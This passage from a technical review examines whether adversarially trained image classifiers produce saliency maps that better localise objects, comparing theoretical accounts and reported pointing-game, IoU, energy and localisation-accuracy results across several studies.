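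The CIFAR-10 budget is presumably on the scale from 0 to 255, since accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.57 points. In logistic regression, penalising the weights works about as well as adversarial training, but in the convolutional networks it works much less well. A possible reason, based on the derivation above, is that the attack penalises the derivative with respect to the pixels, and a deep network can have many zero weights and still have a dense gradient. The theory and the experiments both support the claim that adversarial training makes attribution maps sparser, but neither shows that the remaining attribution lies on the object.

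In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to two-layer ReLU networks, which have one hidden layer of units that replace negative values with zero. They studied a two-class training method closely related to adversarial training. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss. The first is how far an attack within the bound can push the network's output in the wrong direction, and the second is weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights.

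Their theorem describes what happens as the number $n$ of training examples and the number of hidden units grow, while the budget and the weight decay shrink to zero at matched rates (both as $n^{-1/3}$, for instance). A subsequence of the trained networks converges to a classifier with the lowest expected loss that this kind of function can reach. Among all such classifiers, and for l-infinity attacks, the limit minimises

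$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, p(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}} ,$$

where $p$ is the density of the data and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. The Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures how large the weights of an infinitely wide network must be to represent $f$. For an l2 attack, the l2 norm of the gradient replaces the l1 norm.

In this result, the gradient term only chooses between classifiers that reach the lowest loss, so if water helps to recognise ducks, the limiting classifier uses the water. With cross-entropy, only one function reaches the minimum, because the loss is strictly convex and the theorem assumes that the data have a positive density everywhere in the input domain. The gradient term therefore doesn't change the limiting classifier. It could still have an effect at a fixed budget such as 4/255, but the theorem concerns budgets that shrink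 to zero. Lunk and colleagues also note that their objective matches the original adversarial training only for special losses, and that they need weight decay of the same order as the adversarial term.

Their experiments show more directly how the norm matters. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they assigned the labels in a central square by coin flip, so the data did not determine where the classes met. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary in the square. After l-infinity training, parts of the boundary ran parallel to the axes, so only one of the two input values affected the output at those points. After l2 training, the boundary ran roughly diagonally, and both values affected the output.

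For images, they used Hoyer sparsity, which for a gradient with $d$ entries is

$$H(g) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{d}-1}.$$

The sparsity measure is 0 if all the gradient's entries have the same magnitude and 1 if only one differs from zero. Multiplying the gradient by a constant does not change the measure, so shrinking the whole gradient does not raise it. In two-layer networks that separated frogs from ships, it rose from about 0.12 with ordinary training to 0.20 with l-infinity training at a budget of 0.0587 (about 15/255). It also rose with the budget in the l-infinity ImageNet models that Salman and colleagues released. With l2 training on CIFAR-10, it stayed about the same and declined slightly at larger budgets. The increase in sparsity therefore seems specific to l-infinity training, and it cannot explain why l2-trained models also have clearer maps.

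Lunk and colleagues also computed maps for wrong classes. In a photograph of a hummingbird, the gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" were noise in the standard model but sparser and more structured in the robust ones. This is a single photograph, but it illustrates that an orderly map doesn't mean the picture contains evidence for the class.

### Gradients that resemble the image

A review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), uses an l2-trained ResNet-50 to illustrate the recognisable shapes in robust models' gradients. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed an explanation that suits the l2 case. For a linear classifier with two classes and the score $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle$, the Euclidean distance from an image to the decision boundary, where the score is zero, is

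$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x,w\rangle|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta| ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the weights. The gradient of this classifier is simply $w$. For an image of given length, the classifier is therefore most robust when its gradient points in the same direction as the image, or in exactly the opposite one. The gradient then looks like the image or its photographic negative.

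Etmann and colleagues call the corresponding quantity for any network its alignment,

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2},$$

with $f$ as the score of the predicted class. In ReLU networks without bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output), doubling the pixel values doubles every class score, and each score equals $\langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle$. They prove that the alignment of the difference between the predicted class's score and its nearest rival's then equals the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. Most networks have biases, which add a further term and allow robustness and alignment to drift apart.

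To test this, they trained networks with a penalty on the squared l2 norm of the loss gradient instead of training on attacked images. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 at seven penalty strengths, then attacked 1,000 validation images per network. The median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary on both datasets, although it levelled off on MNIST. For individual images, alignment and distance were closely correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. The median of $\langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle$, scaled by the gradient's length, was close to zero in the ImageNet model, so the higher alignment came from a wider spread of positive and negative values. The argument therefore explains the gradients of digit classifiers fairly well but holds only on average for photographs.

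Even where the theory holds, it concerns alignment between the gradient and the whole image. A gradient identical to the photograph would have the highest possible alignment, but it would show the sky and the grass as clearly as the animal. The share of its attribution inside a box around the animal would equal the box's share of the total pixel value, which may be no higher than chance. Alignment also depends on how the pixels are encoded, as Etmann and colleagues point out. Subtracting an average colour from every image changes the alignment, even though the picture stays the same.

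They left the effect of the norm open, but it can be worked out in the linear case. The l-infinity distance to the boundary is $|\langle x,w\rangle|/\|w\|_1$, which for a given image is greatest when all the weight lies on the pixels with the largest absolute values. A gradient that copies the whole image therefore maximizes the distance under l2 but generally not under l-infinity. This argument predicts maps that resemble the image for l2 training and sparser maps for l-infinity training, but it doesn't predict that the maps will single out the object under either norm.

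### Gradients that point to the nearest decision boundary

A map can also improve by describing the classifier better. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) took this approach in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, where "normal" means perpendicular to a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's answer changes from one class to another. For a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary everywhere and shows which pixels put the image on its side of the boundary. A ReLU network's boundary is made of many flat pieces, and the gradient at an image may be perpendicular to an extension of one of these pieces that is not part of the boundary near the image.

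Their Proposition 1 gives a condition under which this error is small. Suppose that the input gradient changes slowly around the image $x$, so that

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\|_2 \le \lambda \|x' - x\|_2$$

for every $x'$ within some radius. If the closest point $x'$ on the boundary lies within that radius, and $n$ is the normal there, then

$$\|n - \nabla f(x)\|_2 \le \lambda \|x - x'\|_2 .$$

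The proof follows directly from taking the gradient at $x'$ as the normal to the boundary. This is not quite right with more than two classes, because the boundary between classes $c$ and $j$ is perpendicular to $\nabla f_c - \nabla f_j$ rather than to $\nabla f_c$ alone. Adversarial training also moves the boundary further away, which by itself loosens the bound. The bound is therefore tighter for robust models only if the gradient becomes steadier (a smaller $\lambda$) by enough to outweigh the greater distance.

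Wang and colleagues used several attacks to look for the closest boundary point to each of 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, then measured the Euclidean distance between the gradient there and the gradient at the original image. The distance averaged 8.48 for a standard ResNet-50, 2.25 for one trained under an l-infinity bound of 4/255, 1.61 at 8/255, and 0.41 for one trained under an l2 bound of 3. They suggest that l2 training gives the smallest distance because l2 is its own dual, so the training penalty and the distance use the same norm.

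These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how long the gradients are. Two perpendicular gradients are about 8.5 apart if each has length 6, but only 0.41 apart if each has length 0.29. Lunk and colleagues found that l-infinity training greatly reduces the l1 norm of the gradient, so unless the gradients are first scaled to a common length, the distance between them can fall even if their directions match no better. Measuring the angle between the gradients would show whether their directions match better.

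If robust models' maps do match the normal to the nearest decision boundary more closely, they are more faithful, at least to that boundary. They are not necessarily more plausible, because the normal highlights the background wherever the classifier relies on it. The proposition predicts cleaner maps in the sense that they give better information about the classifier, but it does not predict what that information is. Wang and colleagues also scored maps against bounding boxes, but those results do not follow from the theorem. They say their analysis covers only methods that use gradients all the way back to the pixels, so it does not apply to GradCAM or masking.

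### Perceptually aligned gradients and the background

Researchers call the general phenomenon perceptually aligned gradients, a term that Kaur, Cohen and Lipton introduced. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) observe that papers use the term in different ways. In some, it means that robust models' gradients highlight relevant parts of the image rather than distracting ones. In others, it means that repeatedly changing an image along the gradient for a class produces a crude picture of that class. The term has also referred to the sharper look of SmoothGrad maps. A network may be able to draw a duck on a pond without its gradient singling out the duck in a photograph, so the ability to synthesize images is weak evidence that a model's gradients overlap with the regions people mark.

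Their explanation assumes that photographs occupy a thin, smooth surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel grids. Moving along the surface changes one plausible image into another, while moving off it adds noise. Lunk and colleagues instead assume that data have positive density throughout the domain, so the two theories cannot both describe the same data exactly.

For random noise $u$, let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part perpendicular to the surface. Srinivas and colleagues measure how much of a network's sensitivity comes from this part, and prove that for very small Gaussian noise

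$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}(x)\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2},$$

where $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the gradient perpendicular to the surface. The reason is that a small perturbation changes the output by about $\langle \nabla f, u\rangle$, whose average square is proportional to the gradient's squared length. A network that reacts less to static, relative to its overall sensitivity, therefore has proportionally less static in its gradient. This predicts a cleaner map, but the background of a photograph lies on the surface too.

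To separate the object from the background, they divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, whose distribution is the same for every class. They then consider the Bayes optimal classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class given the image. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p(y\mid x) = \nabla \log p(x\mid y) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x\mid j).$$

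On distractor pixels, $\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$ is the same for every class $j$. Since the probabilities $p(j \mid x)$ sum to 1, the terms cancel and the gradient there is zero. If the object is the signal and the background is the distractor, the map falls entirely on the object. Of the five accounts, only this one implies that attribution falls on the object.

The condition is hard to meet because the background, formally the image that remains after a mask has removed the signal, must carry no information about the label. A mask that follows the object's outline leaves a hole in the shape of a cat or a dog, which reveals the class. The mask therefore has to cover more than the object, even when cats and dogs appear against exactly the same backgrounds.

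The result also concerns an ideal classifier, and Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that robust networks approximate it. They argue that a robustness penalty discourages sensitivity in every direction, while the classification loss counteracts this only where sensitivity helps to separate the training images. Sensitivity to static doesn't help, so the penalty removes it first. The same reasoning applies to a background with no information about the label, but not to water in photographs of ducks, because using the water lowers the classification loss. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces this behaviour.

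Their measurements support the claim about static. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with l2 attacks and with other robustness methods. They estimated the surface around each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The autoencoder assigned 128 of the 3,072 directions in pixel space to the surface. Standard networks were more sensitive off the surface than along it. As the robustness term grew stronger, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. At still higher strengths, both sensitivities fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

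They also compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator whose gradients estimate how to change a picture to make it more typical of the training data. The two sets of gradients looked more alike as robustness increased, up to an intermediate level, and then less alike, which suggests that a larger perturbation budget does not always give clearer maps. But this comparison doesn't show whether the networks' gradients favour the object over its surroundings. The diffusion model in the main CIFAR-10 experiment used no class labels, and its gradient reflects the structure of the whole picture. A version with class labels gave qualitatively the same result.

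In one experiment, Srinivas and colleagues tested whether robust networks ignore a distractor. They placed an MNIST digit and the letter "A" one above the other, in random order, and trained networks to identify the digit. They then added noise to one or the other. A standard ResNet-18 was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a network trained with l2 attacks. However, the letter is the same in every image and gives no information about the digit, so it fully meets the theory's condition. They concede that there may be no distractor in classification tasks with many classes and varied images, such as ImageNet, because backgrounds differ from class to class. If so, much of the background counts as signal, and even the ideal classifier's gradient would spread beyond the object.

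## Robust and standard models compared against bounding boxes

Most of the theories leave open whether adversarial training moves attribution onto the object, so it has to be measured. A controlled comparison uses a robust and a standard classifier of the same architecture and scores the same kind of map from each against the same boxes. The most direct evidence would be F1, or precision and recall, for models trained under an l-infinity bound. None of the comparisons below reports these scores against boxes. They use localisation accuracy, the pointing game, IoU and energy scores instead, and several of the robust models were trained under an l2 bound or one the researchers did not state.

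### Twelve ImageNet classifiers and nine attribution methods

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi et al., 2022) has the largest comparison, with twelve ImageNet classifiers. Ten are standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2. The other two, PGD-1 and PGD-5, are ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which uses both clean and attacked images. The attack took one step per image for PGD-1 and five for PGD-5.

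They computed up to nine kinds of map for each network. Three use gradients (the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, and gradient-based SHAP) and two use activations (CAM and GradCAM). The other four alter the input: RISE, LIME, Extremal Perturbation, and its predecessor Meaningful Perturbation, which looks for the smallest blurred mask that lowers the class score. They left out CAM for AlexNet and MobileNet-v2.

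Nourelahi and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet's validation set and removed those with more than one box or with a box covering more than half of the picture. A randomly placed peak therefore hits the box less than half the time, compared with 61% for the images that Nishankar and colleagues used, which leaves more room for a difference to show in the pointing game. Nourelahi and colleagues drew 2,000 of the remaining photographs at random. For each architecture, they also drew 2,000 that both the standard and the robust version classify correctly. This second set controls for differences in accuracy, since the robust ResNet-50 classifies 56.25% of clean images correctly and the standard one 76.15%.

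The robust models' training norm is uncertain. Nourelahi and colleagues give an l2 budget of 3, with seven steps of size 0.5, but only for the attacks they used to measure robustness. They may well have used robust models trained under the same bound, but the models' accuracy of 56.25% does not confirm this. It is close to that of two ResNet-50s from Salman and colleagues, one trained at an l2 budget of 5 and the other at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The results therefore provide little evidence about l-infinity training in particular.

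The table gives percentage scores on correctly classified images, with the standard model's score before the arrow and the robust model's after it. Localisation accuracy uses the usual IoU cutoff of 0.5. The averages are calculated from the scores that Nourelahi and colleagues report for the five pairs.

| Method | Pointing game, ResNet-50 | Pointing game, average of five pairs | Localisation accuracy, ResNet-50 | Localisation accuracy, average of five pairs |
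|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 64.5 → 86.2 | 72.5 → 84.2 | 36.5 → 54.1 | 42.2 → 51.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.3 → 86.7 | 79.2 → 85.3 | 40.6 → 51.4 | 44.1 → 45.8 |
| SHAP | 74.1 → 87.4 | 78.6 → 85.2 | 36.3 → 52.2 | 39.3 → 45.9 |
| GradCAM | 92.0 → 92.0 | 85.2 → 85.5 | 66.1 → 67.2 | 62.1 → 62.5 |
| RISE | 93.2 → 92.1 | 91.8 → 91.1 | 52.6 → 65.8 | 50.9 → 62.6 |
| LIME | 81.1 → 78.8 | 79.5 → 76.5 | 45.5 → 47.0 | 45.9 → 45.1 |
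| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.7 → 64.0 | 72.8 → 67.5 | 33.5 → 30.9 | 33.8 → 29.4 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 91.3 → 90.2 | 90.8 → 88.6 | 58.0 → 57.9 | 60.6 → 57.5 |

Gradient-based maps match the bounding boxes clearly better for robust models than for standard ones (p < 0.003 in a rank test on their scores). The difference was not significant in the same test for activation-based or perturbation-based maps. CAM, which the table omits because it has scores for only three pairs, behaves like GradCAM on the ResNet-50.

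Robust training improves the ResNet-50's gradient maps, but they still fall on the object less often than the standard model's GradCAM maps (86.2% against 92.0%). The boxes drawn from them also match the marked boxes less often (54.1% against 66.1%). Someone who only wants a map that falls on the object would do better to change the attribution method than the training, and the model's classification accuracy would stay the same.

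GradCAM scores are nearly the same for the standard and robust models. A standard ResNet-50 may therefore already respond to the right part of the picture, in which case adversarial training mainly removes noise that the gradient picks up between the last layers and the pixels. But GradCAM's 7 by 7 grid may be too coarse to show a small shift, and a pointing score of 92% leaves little room for improvement. Localisation accuracy had more room to improve but rose by only a point.

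### Differences between architectures

ResNet-50, which most researchers in this area use, shows one of the largest effects. Its gradient gains 21.7 points in the pointing game and DenseNet-161's gains 19.9, while GoogLeNet's gains 9.4, MobileNet-v2's 4.2 and AlexNet's 3.4. The five standard gradients score between 64.5% and 79.1%, and the robust ones between 79.9% and 86.2%. Adversarial training therefore narrows the gap between architectures, mostly by raising the two with the lowest standard scores. When Nourelahi and colleagues averaged the pointing score over eight methods, it rose by more than four points for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 but changed by less than half a point for each of the other three.

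Some gradient-based scores are lower for the robust models than for the standard ones. AlexNet's localisation accuracy drops from 43.9% to 36.7% with Integrated Gradients and from 40.0% to 32.9% with SHAP. Its pointing scores for these methods fall by less than a percentage point. The peak of the map is therefore on the object about as often, but the box around the high-scoring pixels fits the object less well. With Integrated Gradients, MobileNet-v2's localisation accuracy stays at about 46%.

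RISE localises objects more accurately on the robust model in every pair, by between 4 and 18 points, although Nourelahi and colleagues conclude that perturbation-based maps as a group do not benefit from robustness. Part of the improvement may come from the settings, because they tuned each perturbation method separately for each network. The RISE masks they used were built on a grid of 6 or 7 cells a side for the standard models but only 3 or 4 for the robust ones. Coarser masks produce broader blobs, and a box around a broad blob may cover more of the object. The settings for Meaningful Perturbation differ even more, with 400 or 500 optimisation steps for the standard models and 10 for the robust ones. For these two methods, the table therefore compares models that also differ in their settings.

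The results also differ on the 2,000 random photographs. The input gradient still improves on both scores for all five pairs, but AlexNet gains only one point in the pointing game. Integrated Gradients has a lower pointing score on the robust model in three of the five pairs. GradCAM's pointing score falls by 1.6 to 5.4 points across all five pairs, and RISE's falls by 5 to 18. This is probably because the random set contains more photographs that the robust model misclassifies. If a study does not match the images for accuracy, robust training can therefore appear to harm GradCAM and RISE, even though most of the loss comes from classification errors.

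The two AdvProp models achieve a good part of the robust model's improvement in attribution maps without the usual loss of accuracy. On clean images, they are slightly more accurate than the standard ResNet-50, at 77.3% for PGD-1 and 77.0% for PGD-5. Their gradients have pointing scores of 75.6% and 73.2%, which is 40% to 50% of the way from the standard model's score to the robust model's. With Integrated Gradients, their localisation accuracy is 51.8% and 49.6%, about the same as the robust model's 51.4%.

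One AdvProp result looks like an error. CAM and GradCAM should give practically the same map for a ResNet-50, and their scores differ by at most 0.3 points for the standard and robust models. For PGD-5, however, the pointing score is 58.8% with GradCAM and 91.1% with CAM. GradCAM was probably computed incorrectly for that network.

### More energy in the box, but the same IoU

Wang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained under an l2 bound of 3. They computed eight kinds of gradient-based map for 1,500 correctly classified ImageNette photographs whose boxes cover less than 80% of the picture. Two of their scores directly measure overlap between the map and the box. The first is the energy score, which here counts only positive attribution. The second, called localization, is the IoU between the box and all pixels with positive attribution.

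| Method | Energy in the box, standard | Energy in the box, l2 of 3 | IoU, standard | IoU, l2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

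Energy rises for every method, while the IoU barely moves. The definition of the IoU score explains why. It sets the threshold at zero, so a pixel with a tiny positive score counts as much as the peak. For the input gradient, about half of the total attribution inside the box is positive and half negative, in both models. Suppose that the signs are random, so that half of the pixels are positive everywhere, and that the box covers a fraction $b$ of the image. Then

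$$\text{IoU} = \frac{b/2}{b + (1-b)/2} = \frac{b}{1+b},$$

which is 0.33 when the box covers half of the picture. The reported value is what random signs would produce with boxes of about that size. Since the calculation uses only the signs, adversarial training can increase the gradient a great deal on the object without changing the score.

By the same estimate, the chance level for the energy score is about 0.5, since it equals the box's share of the image. The standard gradient scores 0.47, which is no better than chance, and the robust gradient scores 0.60, which is moderately better. If the box covers exactly half the image, a score of 0.60 means that pixels inside the box have on average 1.5 times the positive attribution of pixels outside.

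An IoU of 0.33 corresponds to an F1 of 0.5. The IoU comparison is the closest of these to a measurement of F1 against boxes, and it shows no improvement. F1 could still improve with a threshold that selects the top 20% or 40% of pixels, because the score would then reflect the change in energy.

SmoothGrad on the standard model reaches an energy score of 0.55. This is more than half of the improvement that adversarial training gives the plain gradient, and it requires no change to the classifier. On the robust model, SmoothGrad raises the score by only 0.02.

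Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, a method that Wang and colleagues introduced, has the highest scores. It replaces the black baseline of Integrated Gradients with the nearest adversarial example that their attacks can find, so it averages gradients only between the decision boundary and the image. They also tested whether their theory about boundaries relates to localisation. For the standard model, images with a smaller distance between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the boundary tended to have more energy in the box, with a correlation of 0.46. The correlation with the percentage of attribution in the box that is positive was slightly negative, at −0.19, so support for the theory depends on the score.

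Wang and colleagues caution that many boxes miss relevant objects or include too much else. They report box scores for the l2 model but not for their two l-infinity models.

### Birds under an l-infinity bound

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, trained classifiers with an l-infinity budget of 2/255 on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with a box around each bird. They converted each gradient map to greyscale, smoothed it by averaging over 3 by 3 pixels, fitted a box to it, and measured localisation accuracy on 5,794 test photographs.

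| Training of the ResNet-50 | Classification accuracy | Localisation accuracy, input gradient | Localisation accuracy, CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.1% | 50.2% | 60.4% |
| Adversarial training, l-infinity of 2/255 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Attributional robustness training, l-infinity of 2/255 | 77.5% | 82.7% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training raises the gradient's localisation accuracy by 16.5 points, close to the 17.6 points that Nourelahi and colleagues found for their ResNet-50. This agreement is encouraging because the two comparisons use different photographs and classes, and probably different norms. But CAM's accuracy falls by about five points. If a hit also requires the model to predict the right species, the gradient's gain shrinks to 5.5 points (42.0% to 47.5%) and CAM's loss grows to 10.6 points (50.0% to 39.5%), because the robust model makes more classification errors.

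The last row of the table comes from a method that Singh and colleagues designed to make attribution maps stable, so that a small change to the image cannot alter the map much. They start from a bound. Write $g^y(x)$ for the gradient of the correct class's score. By the triangle inequality,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g^y(x+\delta)-g^y(x)\| \;\le\; 2\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g^y(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\| + \varepsilon .$$

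If the gradient stays close to the image itself throughout the bound, it can't change much between neighbouring images. Their training therefore rewards resemblance between the gradient and the image. It measures the distance between the two as one minus the cosine of the angle between them,

$$d(g,x) = 1-\frac{\langle g,x\rangle}{\|g\|_2\,\|x\|_2},$$

and adds to the ordinary loss a multiple of

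$$L_{\text{attr}} = \log\big(1+\exp\big(d(g^{y},x)-d(g^{i^*},x)\big)\big),$$

where $i^*$ is the wrong class with the highest score. The term is small when the correct class's gradient resembles the image and the rival's does not. As in adversarial training, an inner attack first finds a perturbation within the bound that makes this term large, and the update then uses the perturbed image.

This model localises birds far better than the adversarially trained one, but its training method protects less against attacks. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, a classifier trained with this method labelled 37.6% of attacked images correctly, compared with 44.1% after adversarial training. Training that acts directly on the gradient can therefore improve the map more than adversarial training does, even if the classifier is less robust. The added term rewards resemblance to the whole photograph,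 not just to the bird, so it does not by itself explain why the boxes fit so well.

The architecture matters here too. A standard VGG network, an older convolutional design, had a gradient localisation accuracy of 72.5%, higher than the adversarially trained ResNet-50's. The attributional training raised it only to 76.5%. As with the ImageNet classifiers, the ResNet-50's gradient is unusually poor before such training, which leaves the most room for improvement.

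### The effect of a smaller budget

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, asked whether the better maps require strong robustness. They first trained CIFAR-10 classifiers under l-infinity bounds of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The model trained at 1/255 was as accurate on clean images as the standard one, but classified only 4.5% of images correctly under an attack of 8/255. Its gradients still looked aligned with the images, much like those of the more robust models.

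ResNet-50s adversarially trained on the bird photographs at budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 had localisation accuracies of 77.9%, 74.6% and 69.9%. Classification accuracy also fell as the budget grew, from 78.7% to 70.0%. At the smallest budget, it was only 2.4 points lower than the standard model's.

The size of the gain over standard training is less certain, because the table of Aggarwal and colleagues probably compares CAM on the standard model with gradients on the robust ones. The table gives the standard ResNet-50 a localisation accuracy of 60.37%, exactly the score that Singh and colleagues report for CAM on the same dataset, and the two papers share three authors. The robust scores look like gradient scores. At a budget of 2, the localisation accuracy of 69.9% is near the 66.7% of Singh and colleagues' gradient and far from the 55.2% of their CAM, and the classification accuracies are almost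 identical. Compared with the standard gradient's 50.2%, the gain at the smallest budget would be about 28 points instead of 18. The match at a budget of 2 also suggests that the budgets are l-infinity budgets in units of 1/255, which is not stated for the bird experiment.

The decline with a larger budget appears among the robust models, so it does not depend on this baseline. It fits Srinivas and colleagues' finding that robust gradients most closely resemble those of an image generator at intermediate robustness. Results from three budgets on one dataset can't establish the best budget for other photographs, and distinguishing 200 similar kinds of bird may require finer detail than separating the classes of ImageNet.

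### Masks in place of boxes

Singh and colleagues also tested maps against segmentation masks on 849 flower photographs. A hit required the correct class and an IoU of at least 0.5 between the mask and the region selected from the map. IoU converts directly into F1, so this is the closest result to F1 for l-infinity training in these comparisons. The bound was presumably 8/255, the value they state for their main experiments on the same flowers.

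With Integrated Gradients, the share of hits rose from 33.7% for the standard model to 42.2% with adversarial training and 60.4% with attributional robustness training. With the input gradient, the share hardly changed with adversarial training (from 24.4% to 24.6%) but reached 31.7% with attributional robustness training. Requiring a correct class makes little difference here, because the standard and robust flower classifiers in the main experiments differed by only 1.3 points in accuracy.

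The input gradient gained 16.5 points against boxes on birds but nothing against masks on flowers. Much of this difference could come from the scoring method, since a gradient that only traces outlines can produce a good box but has low recall against a mask. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients scales each pixel's attribution by its brightness, so it can give more weight to the inside of a bright flower. But the experiments also differ in their subjects, budgets and architectures, and no one has scored the same maps against both boxes and masks.

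Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, drew foreground masks by hand for 1,200 images from STL-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took 40 images per class from each of three levels of classifier confidence. They scored each attribution map by dividing the average attribution of the foreground pixels by that of the background pixels, which they called a signal-to-noise ratio. A map with no information about the object has an expected ratio near 1, whatever the object's size.

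The comparison of ordinary and adversarial training covered three architectures and six attribution methods. The ratio was higher after adversarial training for every method except guided backpropagation. For the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the robust models' ratio also rose significantly with confidence. In the four photographs with plotted score distributions, the main change was a drop in attribution on the background.

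Santos and colleagues give the perturbation budget for adversarial training as 0.13 without naming the norm. If they rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, this would correspond to an l-infinity budget of about 8/255. If the pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, it would be about 33/255, which is hard to reconcile with the 83% clean accuracy of one of their robust CIFAR-10 models. They also found that the maps of different architectures correlate more strongly with each other after adversarial training, for every method except GradCAM. This matches the gradient scores of the five ImageNet architectures, which also move closer together.

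The evidence for medical images is more informal. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) compares input gradients for correctly classified photographs of skin lesions at several l2 budgets. The researchers judged by eye which maps were most coherent. The gradients lined up well with the lesions at budgets of 4 and 7, but some noise returned at 9. This worsening at 9 resembles the decline that Aggarwal and colleagues measured on birds, though it rests on opinion about a few pictures. A lesion on plain skin is also often the only visible structure, so a map that follows any visible structure would look correct.

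### Which results conflict, and why

The table brings together the main results. Scores are percentages except where they are fractions, and all the models scored against boxes are ResNet-50s.

| Study | Training bound | Images and marked region | Method and score | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nourelahi and colleagues | Not stated (attacks use l2 of 3) | 2,000 ImageNet photographs, boxes of at most half the image | Gradient, pointing game | 64.5 | 86.2 |
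| Nourelahi and colleagues | As above | As above | GradCAM, pointing game | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | l2 of 3 | 1,500 ImageNette photographs, boxes under 80% of the image | Gradient, energy in the box | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Wang and colleagues | l2 of 3 | As above | Gradient, IoU of positive pixels | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Singh and colleagues | l-infinity of 2/255 | 5,794 birds, boxes | Gradient, localisation accuracy | 50.2 | 66.7 |
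| Singh and colleagues | l-infinity of 2/255 | As above | CAM, localisation accuracy | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Singh and colleagues | l-infinity, presumably 8/255 | 849 flowers, masks | Gradient, correct class and IoU of at least 0.5 | 24.4 | 24.6 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Probably l-infinity of 0.5/255 | Birds, boxes | Probably gradient, localisation accuracy | 60.4 (probably CAM) | 77.9 |
| Santos and colleagues | 0.13, norm not stated | 1,200 STL-10 photographs, masks | Six methods, foreground-to-background ratio | – | Higher for five of six |

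The largest disagreement among the results comes from the choice of attribution method. Every comparison that scores the input gradient against boxes finds that the robust ResNet-50 does better than the standard one on at least one measure. Methods that do not carry the gradient all the way back to the pixels show small or inconsistent changes, except that RISE's localisation accuracy rises. Robust models therefore have better maps mainly when the maps are input gradients, and the size of the improvement depends on how poor the standard model's gradient map was.

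The choice of score explains why Wang and colleagues find an effect in one column of their results and none in another, and it probably contributes to the difference between the birds and the flowers. It may also explain why Santos and colleagues find higher ratios for GradCAM while its pointing score on ImageNet does not change. The ratio rises whenever attribution shifts from background to foreground, even if the peak was already on the object. But Santos and colleagues use much smaller photographs and less accurate models, so the choice of score may not fully explain the difference.

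The five-point fall of CAM on birds is harder to explain. On ImageNet, CAM's localisation accuracy rose by between 0.8 and 3.3 points for the three pairs tested on correctly classified images. On random photographs it changed by about a point in either direction, so including misclassified images does not seem enough to explain the fall. The l-infinity bound, the closely related classes or the threshold could be responsible. A fixed threshold would penalise a model whose CAM maps concentrate on the bird's head, but Nourelahi and colleagues used Choe and colleagues' framework, which is meant to give each set of maps its own best threshold.

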